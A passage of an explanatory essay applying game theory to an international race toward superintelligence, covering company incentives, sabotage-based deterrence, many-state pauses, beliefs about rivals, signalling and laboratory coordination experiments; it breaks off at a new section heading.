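Another reader of *The Manhattan Trap* thought commercial pressure at home could overwhelm the governments' shared interest and turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and would be worth $500 billion if it built superintelligence first and kept control. If it counts only money, the most it can lose is its current $100 billion, whether a disaster bankrupts it or causes human extinction. By Papenhausen's formula, the company would rather race alone than join a pause unless the probability of catastrophe is above 1/(1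 + 100/400), or 80 percent. So even if all of a country's citizens wanted a pause, several of its companies could still each prefer to race.

Executives care about more than money. Fudenberg and Koh report that after Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced their support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. The executives' support fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, since players in both prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Public statements also commit companies to little, so the support is weak evidence of what any of them would do if the others stopped.

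*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, includes differing views on how dangerous speed is. Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as their systems become more capable. Sarah Kreps is more worried about a long, murky period before AGI arrives, when states could misjudge each other, and thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable.

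A government can pass a law that binds all its companies at once and punish those that break it, which it can't do to a foreign state. If it does, rivalry at home need not change the game between governments. But if the American government doesn't act, a race between American companies looks from Beijing much like a race by the United States, so a Chinese government that would pause if the United States did might race in response. American officials would then have good evidence that China was racing, and both countries would end up in the worse equilibrium of an assurance game, although neither government had decided on that outcome.

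In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the United States risks provoking a race of this kind. They say Americans have come to believe they are in a race, but China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Executives who want fewer restrictions have an interest in persuading officials that China is racing, whether or not it is.

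Companies might also help enforce an agreement. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Firms would join to avoid being shut out of lucrative markets, to earn higher prices from governments and to get state help with the cost of complying. These rewards would change a company's payoffs much as a penalty for racing would. But the cartel would separate military from civilian systems, and a civilian project could still reach superintelligence.

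### More than two states

If any one state can cause a disaster, a pause works only if every capable state joins it. Suppose ten states each pause independently with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten pause is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent.

Under Papenhausen's payoffs, with a 20 percent probability of catastrophe and every racing state equally likely to finish first, a state with one rival should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause. With nine rivals, each 90 percent likely to pause, the state does slightly better to race. There is a 39 percent chance that all nine pause, in which case racing lowers the state's payoff by 1. If any rival races, joining in raises the state's payoff by between 0.16, if all nine race, and 0.8, if only one does. Weighted by probability, the gains come to 0.42 and the loss to 0.39.

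| Number of states | Chance that all pause, if each does so with probability 0.9 | How likely each rival must be to pause before a state should |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 44% |
| 3 | 73% | 65% |
| 5 | 59% | 80% |
| 10 | 35% | 91% |

Adding more states doesn't turn this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state whose rivals had all paused would still rather pause. But it makes it much harder for each state to be confident enough to pause. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect a moratorium to be rational in fewer cases when there are more players, though they have not yet modelled this. They consider two players a legitimate simplification for now.

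The calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because states don't decide independently. If eight smaller states would follow whatever the United States and China did together, the chance of a full pause would be close to the chance that those two agreed. The smaller states don't all have to be willing, either. In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union came to see a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks the leading AI states might find a similar interest in containing AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons. But he expects violations to be far harder to detect, because the same research has so many peaceful uses.

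A state with no hope of winning the AI race may be more dangerous than one that is close behind. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja are defending Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a proposal that Dan Hendrycks made earlier in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival seeking dominance through superintelligence would disable the rival's project, starting with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres if necessary. If every state expects this, none has much reason to seek dominance that way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and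 Wang think states are already more or less in this position, because frontier AI depends on huge, visible data centres and fragile supply chains. They want to make the situation more stable with agreed warnings, gradual escalation and inspections.

The threat of sabotage lowers T, the payoff from racing while the other state pauses. When the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent, Papenhausen's payoffs give a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 0.5 and R, the payoff from a joint pause, is 0. Suppose a paused state would sabotage a racing rival with an 80 percent chance of success, and a successful attack leaves the racer with R minus 0.25 for wrecked equipment and wasted money. T then falls to 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.25, or −0.1. This is below R, so a state no longer wants to break a joint pause.

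The threat also raises S, because a state that pauses alone is no longer defenceless. In the example, S rises from −1.4 to −0.28, before subtracting the attacker's own losses from the attack. P is −0.45 if two racing states don't attack each other. If the attacker's losses are less than 0.17, pausing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is harmony. If they are greater, the game is an assurance game.

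Critics at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or suffers an attack. If the attack does the racer no further harm, T in the example is 0.1, a small gain but still more than R, so a state would still break a joint pause. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma if carrying out an attack lowers the attacker's payoff by more than 0.17, and becomes chicken if it lowers it by less. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protecting its project, and by ignoring warnings it would reveal its intentions while its rivals still had time to act. They also doubt that any state would press on regardless of the consequences.

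The extra loss can be small if sabotage usually works. With an 80 percent chance of success, a loss of 0.125, an eighth of the value of winning, is enough to bring T down to R. With a 50 percent chance, the loss has to be 0.5. So the proposal depends more on whether states can and will carry out an attack than on how much damage it does.

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that states can sabotage each other's AI projects. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither of two rival states could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible at present because most laboratories have lax security, and protecting them would take a long time and slow their work.

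### When would a state attack?

The proposal's name alludes to mutual assured destruction, under which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still retaliate. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI progress comes in many small steps, so a state could keep enlarging its data centres and training runs without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to strike.

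Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation. They argue that deterrence can also work without a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. One objection is that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time at months or years.

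Even a clear line is useful only if rivals can see when someone crosses it, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of them are imprecise. Two governments with the same evidence might disagree about who is ahead. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and a mistake could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such mistakes are possible but blame the race, which they think would tempt states to attack with or without their proposal.

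States have a strong motive to attack early because, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues, nobody could credibly threaten a second strike against a state that already controlled AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore rely on attacks before a project is finished, not on retaliation afterwards. Mazarr objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first.

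The two sides also disagree about protecting data centres. Mazarr wants states to harden and disperse them, so that nobody expects an attack to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that rivals would see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. In the earlier example, protection that cut the chance of successful sabotage from 80 to 20 percent would raise T to 0.35 and bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which they consider dangerously unstable.

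### Would China want to attack?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher who has reviewed the debate, estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months and, if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgements, and a six-month delay is much shorter than a lasting pause. Delaney thinks that whether restraint lasted would depend on each side's ability to verify what the other was doing.

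Fearon's argument bears on the first of those numbers. He doubts that AGI could find and destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or block every way of delivering them. If he is right, the winner of a race could not conquer another nuclear power, or even coerce it over anything vital. Winning would be worth less and losing would be less frightening. T would fall even without a threat of sabotage, but a rival would also have less reason to carry out such a threat. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, cautions that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. He also suggests that China might not want to attack, and could instead let the Americans reach AGI first, copy their work and try to make better use of it.

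A leading state could make an attack less likely by convincing its rival that it would not abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a game in stages. The leader sends a signal about its intentions, and the rival then either starts a preventive conflict or waits. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose the rival would lose 2 in a preventive conflict, 10 if the leader dominated it, and nothing in peace. The rival should attack if it thinks the leader is more than 20 percent likely to exploit the advantage.

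Words alone would probably not bring that estimate below 20 percent. As a stronger commitment, Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a replacement without this safeguard. He thinks the United States may be unwilling to constrain itself that much. Mazarr would have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, although he accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His plan also requires the United States to keep up in AI development, so the plan might prevent a war without stopping the race.

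### When both states sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat sabotage as a response to a bid for dominance. In the opening game of Root's RAND paper, a state also gains by sabotaging a rival that cooperates. Suppose two cooperating states get 4 each, and sabotage adds 1 to the saboteur's payoff and takes 3 from the victim's. These numbers are illustrative and not Root's. A lone saboteur gets 5 and its victim 1, while two saboteurs get 2 each. Each state gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both sabotage than when both cooperate, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with sabotage in place of racing.

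Root then adds three complications one at a time: "wonder weapons" that might follow from a breakthrough in AGI, repeated rounds, and pre-emptive strikes. Each makes competition fiercer. This is surprising for repeated rounds, because the threat of later punishment can sustain a pause in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One possible reason is that sabotage can leave the victim unable to respond, since a state that has lost its data centres can't punish anyone by racing.

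The opening game leaves out the danger both states share. Root's final version adds cumulative risks from misuse, from loss of control and from the spread of the technology, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. In the illustration, if both states lose 2 whenever either one sabotages, a lone saboteur gets 3, less than the 4 it would get if both cooperated. A state facing a saboteur still does better to sabotage too, getting 0 instead of −1, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. Root has in mind cooperation on nonproliferation, and two states could agree to keep AGI out of other hands while continuing to race each other.

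## Beliefs about the danger and about the rival's beliefs

Two governments can both prefer a joint pause to any other outcome and still race because neither is confident enough that the other will stop. How confident they need to be depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is and how much they fear losing the race. Each government's decision also depends on what it thinks the other believes, which satellites can't observe the way they can observe data centres.

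### How much confidence a pause requires

Suppose a state in an assurance game puts the probability that its rival will pause at q. It can expect qR + (1 − q)S if it pauses and qT + (1 − q)P if it races. Pausing is therefore better if q(R − T) is larger than (1 − q)(P − S), that is, if the gain from joining a rival's pause outweighs the loss from pausing alone, each weighted by its probability. The two are equal at the required confidence:

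q* = (P − S)/((P − S) + (R − T))

In Papenhausen's one-round model, with payoffs of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for disaster, P − S is 1 − p and R − T is 10p − 1, so the required confidence is (1 − p)/(9p). The last column of the table shows what happens if a state thinks losing is as bad as disaster.

| Catastrophe probability (p) | Required confidence if losing is −1 | Required confidence if losing is −9 |
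|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 96% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

If the danger is 12 percent, the states are already in an assurance game, but a government will still race if it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its rival will. At 50 percent, a government should pause even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

In both columns, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a catastrophe probability of 10 percent. But the fear of losing makes pausing alone much worse, because a state that pauses alone is sure to come second, while a state that joins the race has an even chance of winning. At a catastrophe probability of 20 percent, this fear raises the required confidence in the rival's pause from 44 to 80 percent. The argument that a Chinese victory would be terrible is therefore a reason to want very good evidence that China has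 stopped.

The formula is simpler in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, where the alternative to racing is careful development. There P − S is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country gains by improving its odds of coming first. R − T is the shared danger, c, minus that same gain. The two add up to c, so

q* = (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

In the earlier example, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain is 1.6. Doubling the danger, c, from 2 to 4 halves how confident a country needs to be that its rival will be careful, from 80 percent to 40 percent.

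### Stable but fragile

A government with no idea what its rival will do might treat the two moves as equally likely. In a symmetric assurance game, the better move on that assumption is called *risk-dominant*. Pausing is risk-dominant if the required confidence is below 50 percent. In Papenhausen's example, this happens when p is above about 18 percent.

If states put the chance of disaster between 10 and 18 percent, a joint pause is stable only while each is fairly sure the other will pause. At 15 percent, a rumour that lowered a government's confidence in its rival from 90 to 60 percent would make it race, but at 30 percent the government would still pause. The range in which a pause is fragile widens as states fear losing more, and runs from 10 to 40 percent if they consider losing as bad as disaster.

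Game theorists have disagreed about which equilibrium rational players should expect. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who devised risk dominance, also gave weight to which equilibrium was better for everyone. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) recounts that Harsanyi later decided to rely on risk dominance alone. On that view, we should expect two governments that both put the danger at 15 percent to race, although both would be better off if they both paused.

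### When the two governments see different dangers

In the analysis so far, both states share one estimate of the danger. Abraham and colleagues also assume this in their model, but they acknowledge that countries may interpret the same evidence differently.

Suppose the American government puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent and the Chinese government puts it at 5 percent. With Papenhausen's payoffs, racing is dominant for China, so an American government that knows the Chinese estimate will race too. The result would be the same if the estimates were swapped.

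Even so, both would have preferred a joint pause to the race. By their own estimates, the United States gets −1.8 from the race and China gets −0.45, while both would get 0 from a pause. China would gain 0.5 by breaking a pause, so a reliable penalty larger than that would hold it to an agreement. The alternative is to persuade China that the danger is greater, but a small change in its estimate might not be enough. If that estimate rose from 5 to 12 percent, the game would be an assurance game for both, but China would still need to be 81 percent confident that the United States would pause before it paused too.

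For two unequal states, pausing is risk-dominant if the levels of confidence each needs that the other will pause add up to less than 100 percent. With estimates of the danger at 20 and 12 percent, the sum is about 126 percent. It would fall below 100 if the more worried government raised its estimate from 20 to about 38 percent, or if the less worried one raised its estimate from 12 to about 17. In this example, evidence that persuades the less worried government therefore helps much more than evidence that further alarms the other.

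The states can also race because each underestimates how worried the other is. Suppose both put the danger at 20 percent, but each thinks the other puts it at 5 percent. Each expects its rival to race, so both race. Neither will discover its mistake by watching the other, because a worried government that expects a race behaves just like an unworried one.

Correcting that mistake may not be enough. Suppose each government now knows that its rival is worried, but thinks the rival still sees it as unworried. Each then expects the other to race in response, so it races too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) lists this sort of error among the possible causes of an unintended nuclear war, describing it as "a correct apprehension of the enemy's misapprehension of ours".

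A government can make the same mistake at any further level, for instance about what its rival thinks it believes about the rival's own beliefs. This cannot happen when both estimates are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. If two governments receive the same scientific report in private, each knows what it contains. If their scientists present it to both leaders together, each government also knows that the other has heard it. Abraham and colleagues think the two countries would need ways to share information that create common knowledge of the risks, as well as ways to check on each other.

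Even if a 20 percent estimate of the danger were common knowledge between two governments, both equilibria would remain, because each government could still expect the other to race. A pause doesn't require certainty about the rival's estimate. Suppose a government's estimate is either 20 percent (worried) or 5 percent, and each government thinks its rival is 70 percent likely to be worried. If worried governments pause, a worried government can be 70 percent confident that its rival will pause, which is more than the 44 percent it needs. But if estimates can fall anywhere between 5 and 20 percent, much smaller doubts about the rival may be enough to start a race.

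### How a small doubt spreads

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players who fully understood their situation could still be victims of it. Each might attack because it feared being attacked, and knowing that the other was also afraid might increase that fear. A small initial chance of attack might grow through what Schelling called a "multiplier" effect.

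Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, explain that the initial chance of an attack in Schelling's formal model comes from false alarms. If each side knows that the other may attack by mistake, each has a little more reason to strike first, which gives the other more reason still. Baliga and Sjöström note that talking cannot solve the problem if its source is a faulty warning system. In an AI pause, the equivalent would be a false report that the rival had restarted a forbidden project, and the remedy would be better detection.

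van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that tiny errors about the game itself can also decide the outcome. Each player sees the true payoffs with a small error. As the errors shrink towards zero, repeatedly ruling out moves that cannot be rational leaves only the risk-dominant one. The proof covers games with two players and two moves each.

Suppose the two governments estimate the probability of catastrophe separately, and each estimate is within one percentage point of the truth. A government that estimates 15 percent knows that the danger is above the 10 percent crossover and that its rival's estimate is at least 13 percent. But a rival at 13 percent could not rule out that the first government was at 11, and a government at 11 could not rule out that its rival was at 9, where racing is dominant. So both governments know that they are in an assurance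 game, and each knows that the other knows it, but it is not common knowledge.

A government whose estimate is just above 10 percent will pause only if it is nearly certain that its rival will too. But the rival's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is roughly an even chance that the rival is slightly less worried and will race, and the government therefore races. Once governments just above 10 percent are sure to race, the same reasoning applies to those with slightly higher estimates, and so on up to about 18 percent, where an even chance that the rival will pause is enough for a government to pause too. This is why a game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the risk-dominant move as roughly the best response to a uniform belief, which treats every possibility as equally likely.

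The argument shows that governments that put the danger below 18 percent will race, but not that those with higher estimates will pause. To show that they will pause, it would also need a level of danger at which pausing is better whatever the rival does. Papenhausen's model has no such level short of certain disaster. If a second project adds danger of its own, as in the extended version of Conitzer's game, there is such a level, and the reasoning can work down from it as well as up from low estimates.

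### When almost nobody wants a race

In van Damme and Carlsson's model, the players' estimates are closely linked because both observe the same game. Baliga and Sjöström instead assume that each state has private motives unrelated to the other's, such as a leader's taste for prestige or other uses for the money. They model an arms race, in which arming corresponds to racing to build frontier AI.

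If neither state arms, both get 0. Arming lowers a state's payoff by c, and only that state knows its own c. A state that arms alone also gains μ, and a state that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses d. Baliga and Sjöström assume that d is larger than any possible c, so every state arms if it is sure that its rival will. A state with c below μ arms whatever its rival does. A state with c above μ is in an assurance game, because it would rather not arm if its rival doesn't.

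Let d be 10 and μ be 0.05, and let the cost c be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 5. Only 1 percent of states then have a cost low enough to arm regardless of what the rival does. But a 1 percent chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 0.1, so states with slightly higher costs arm too, and the share that arms rises to 3 percent. That gives still more states a reason to arm, and the share rises to 7, 15, 31, 62 and finally 100 percent. Both states arm with certainty, although 99 percent of states would not arm if they were sure the rival would not.

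Doubt can lead states to arm even where risk dominance favours not arming. If costs ran up to 8 instead of 5, the doubt would spread more slowly but still reach every state. Two states with costs of 7 would then both arm, although not arming would be risk-dominant between them if they knew each other's costs.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the race is certain, however small μ is, if, for every possible cost c, the probability that a state's cost is at most c, multiplied by d, is at least c. They call this the *multiplier condition*. It holds when costs are spread evenly and fails when states with fairly low costs are rare enough. Suppose 1 percent of states had costs near 0 and 99 percent had costs near 3. The doubt would not spread, because no state would accept a cost of 3 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 10.

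In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's 1997 model, states are either "greedy" and want war or "security seekers" and want peace. Baliga and Sjöström point out that security seekers in this model have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare. Whether a small doubt about a rival is dangerous therefore depends on whether many states fall between the two types. Many may do so on AI, since a government could put the risk of catastrophe anywhere from negligible to overwhelming.

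The race is certain, however, only if both states are unsure of each other's costs. Suppose one state's cost were common knowledge. In the example, that state could safely stay unarmed if its cost were above about 0.15, as about 97 percent of possible costs are, because only the 1 percent of rivals that always arm would take advantage of it. One government whose fear of superintelligence was beyond doubt might therefore be enough to stop this kind of spiral, even if its rival's views stayed secret.

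Neither model fits a pause exactly. States' estimates of the probability of catastrophe concern the same fact and draw on much of the same research, so they should be correlated, as van Damme and Carlsson assume. A leader's desire to win is more like the private motives in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Those motives matter equally whether or not the rival arms. In Papenhausen's model, however, the fear of catastrophe matters much more when the rival has paused, because a state that joins an existing race adds no danger.

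### Can a promise help?

Two governments could try to remove a mistaken doubt by telling each other that they intend to pause. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such a promise may reveal nothing. Charness gives Aumann's example, in which R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0. A state that intends to race gets 8 if its rival pauses and 7 if its rival races, so it will also promise to pause. Since both kinds of state make the same promise, the rival learns nothing from it.

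The argument holds only if T is larger than P, which is true in Papenhausen's model at every level of danger. When the danger is 20 percent, for example, a racing state gets −1 if its rival pauses and −1.8 if its rival also races. In the stag hunt described earlier, T equals P because a hare is worth the same whatever the companion does, so a hunter has no reason to lie about his plans.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would work anyway. A state that promises to pause, and expects its rival to believe the promise and pause too, does best by keeping its word. Farrell also thought Aumann's objection was compelling if a player chooses a move before sending a message, but less clearly so if the message comes first. A government that has already approved a secret project has good reason to promise a pause anyway, whereas a promise made before either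 side has decided might influence both. Schlag and Vida (2015), in *Believing when Credible*, draw a similar distinction between talk about future plans and talk about past actions. Charness tested Farrell's point in an experiment with real players.

Baliga and Sjöström found a way for messages to be informative even though every state wants its rival to disarm. Having tough states say "Hawk" and mild ones say "Dove" fails because the tough states would also say "Dove". Their solution divides states into three groups, which, according to their equations, behave as follows with the numbers used above (d = 10, μ = 0.05, costs between 0 and 5).

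| Kind of state | Share of states | Message | If rival says Dove | If rival says Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest costs) | About 7% | Dove | Arms | Arms |
| Fairly tough | About 11% | Hawk | Arms | Does not arm |
| Normal (highest costs) | About 81% | Dove | Does not arm | Arms |

The fairly tough states say "Hawk" because they care most about matching their rival's move, and saying so openly lets them predict what the rival will do. Two states that both say "Hawk" can trust each other not to arm, because the toughest states never admit to being tough. By identifying themselves, the fairly tough states also break the chain through which doubt spreads from the toughest states to the normal ones. Two states that both say "Dove" know they are probably both normal. A normal state will occasionally meet an insincere dove and lose 10, but this is rare enough that the risk is worth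 taking. Baliga and Sjöström's example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935.

In this example, talk raises the chance that neither state arms from zero to about 68 percent. If only 0.1 percent of states would arm regardless, instead of 1 percent, the chance rises to about 88 percent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it approaches certainty as such states become rarer. But they note that there is always an equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says, so talk can help but isn't guaranteed to. The theorem also gives no reason to expect talk to help if the rival is quite likely to put the danger below 10 percent, where racing is dominant.

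### Signals that cost something

A government could make its promise more believable by giving something up. Kydd considered a game with several rounds, in which a state's early decisions about arms could show which kind of state it was. The same reasoning applies to a pause.

Suppose both governments can first make a visible sacrifice, such as dismantling a large data centre, and a worried government pauses only if both have done so. With Papenhausen's payoffs, a government that puts the danger at 20 percent gets 0 from a joint pause and −1.8 from a race. If it were sure that its rival was worried too, it would give up as much as 1.8 to bring about the pause. A government that puts the danger at 5 percent might make the same sacrifice to deceive its rival into pausing, and then race alone. It would get 0.5 from racing alone and −0.45 if both raced, so it would give up at most 0.95. A sacrifice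 worth between 0.95 and 1.8 therefore shows that a government is worried, while a smaller one could be a trick.

A government unsure whether its rival was worried would sacrifice less, because it might be the only one to do so. If each thought there was only an even chance that the other was worried, the range would fall to about 0.48 to 0.9. The calculation also assumes that both kinds of government lose the same amount by making the sacrifice. Giving up computing power should be a better signal than giving up money, since a government planning to race needs the computers more. The signal would be weaker if a government could hide a second data centre.

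Katzke and Futerman suggest another approach, in which one state credibly commits to pausing if the other does. In an assurance game, this would be enough to make the other state willing to pause. It would also work when two worried governments each think the other is unworried, since neither would have to pause first. The other state still has to believe the commitment, however, and Katzke and Futerman consider a public statement fairly weak because a government that breaks its word loses mainly its reputation.

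### Not knowing who is ahead

A government may understand its rival's fears without knowing how close the rival is to success. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this kind of uncertainty. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the probability that the technology works without a disaster. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − η if its rival does, where η measures the enmity between them. Both states get 0 if there is a disaster.

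How safe the race is depends much on how decisive it is, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. Decisiveness is roughly the opposite of the uncertainty in Roussel and colleagues' model and, as in that model, a less predictable race is usually safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. The race is at least as dangerous when each state knows only its own capability as when neither does, because a state that learns it is weak may take risks to make up for it. If both capabilities are published, two states that discover they are far apart compete less, but two that discover they are close may abandon safety to get ahead.

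In their main simulation, the harm from publishing outweighs the benefit only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, on a scale where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44. In the extreme case where the slightest lead wins, the leader's safety level is its capability lead divided by the level of enmity (η), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risks, one that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster if it wins, and one that is 0.09 ahead accepts a 90 percent chance.

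They see both dangers in history. In the late 1950s, for example, the United States built up its missiles because it mistakenly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. They conclude that openness about capabilities is most useful early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and that it can backfire in the final stages.

So for a pause, it matters what inspectors report besides whether a rival has stopped. If the pause has already failed, evidence that a rival is almost level could make the race more reckless. But states in this model can't pause and can only choose how carefully to develop the technology, so the model doesn't show how such evidence would affect a decision to stop.

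The model also assumes that both states know how decisive the race is and how much risk they take by cutting corners, so they cannot disagree about either. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption that both know how decisive it is. A state that doubted whether a small lead would matter might still cut corners if it thought its rival believed it would. The researchers also warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous. A government that exaggerated the value of a short lead to win support at home could therefore give its rival a reason to hurry.

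## Laboratory experiments and simulated AI races

In an assurance game, theory allows both a joint pause and a race, and it doesn't settle whether talking will help the players reach a joint pause. Economists have studied this by paying people, mostly students, to play such games. The experimenter chooses the payoffs, so these studies can show how people behave in a given game, but not which game the United States and China are in.

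### Groups, pairs and stakes

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known coordination experiment. In it, 107 students in groups of 14 to 16 played ten rounds without talking. In each round, every student secretly chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each student's earnings rose with the lowest effort in the group and fell with their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. A single student could therefore lower the whole group's earnings, just as any one state could ruin a pause.

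In the first round, 33 students chose an effort of 7 and only 2 chose 1. Within a few rounds the lowest effort in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 77 students were choosing it. But when students played with the same single partner throughout, most pairs settled on 7.

A student deciding between 7 and 1 should choose 7 if there is at least an even chance that nobody else will choose 1. That requires 50 percent confidence in a single partner, but about 95 percent confidence in each of 15 others who decide independently. The United States and China are closer to the fixed pair than to the large group, as long as no third country can build the same systems.

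The students knew all the payoffs. Crawford (1997) notes in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that they were unsure only about what other players would do. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to this "strategic uncertainty". Two governments could likewise agree completely about the danger of AI and still end up in a race.

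The size of the stakes also affects behaviour. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, 2001) compared three games in which hunting the stag paid better on average only if a player was more than 80 percent confident that the other would hunt it too. A shared stag always paid each player 45, and a lone stag hunter got nothing. In the version with the largest incentives, a hare paid 40 if the other player also hunted one and 35 if not. In the version with the smallest, it paid 12 if the other player also hunted one and 42 if not. A player who hunted the stag while the other hunted a hare therefore gave up 40 in the first version and 12 in the second.

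Players met changing partners from a group of eight over 75 rounds. They gave up on the stag, the cooperative choice, much more often when the incentives were large, although the confidence in a partner's cooperation needed to justify choosing it was the same. If governments need to be 80 percent confident that others will pause before doing so themselves, raising all the stakes in proportion might therefore make them quicker to race.

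### Does talking help?

Players do far better in stag hunts when they can communicate. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) used a game in which hunting stag together earned each player 1,000 points, hunting hare always earned 800, and hunting stag alone earned nothing. In the later rounds, pairs who could not communicate never hunted stag together. Pairs did so 53 percent of the time when one player could announce a move first, and 91 percent of the time when both could. A player who makes the only announcement still can't be sure the other believed it.

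Unlike the hunters in that game, players in Aumann's harder case have a reason to lie. Charness tested this case and found that promises still worked well if players sent them before choosing a move, but much less well if the sender had already chosen.

Talk is less reliable in a prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance game. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, review earlier experiments and conclude that talk sometimes raises cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma even though the promises are not credible, depending on how people communicate. It works best when a small group meets face to face and exchanges promises its members feel bound to keep. It also helps when players can punish each other. A summit between two leaders might therefore do some good even in a prisoner's dilemma, though the evidence is much weaker than for an assurance game.

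### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

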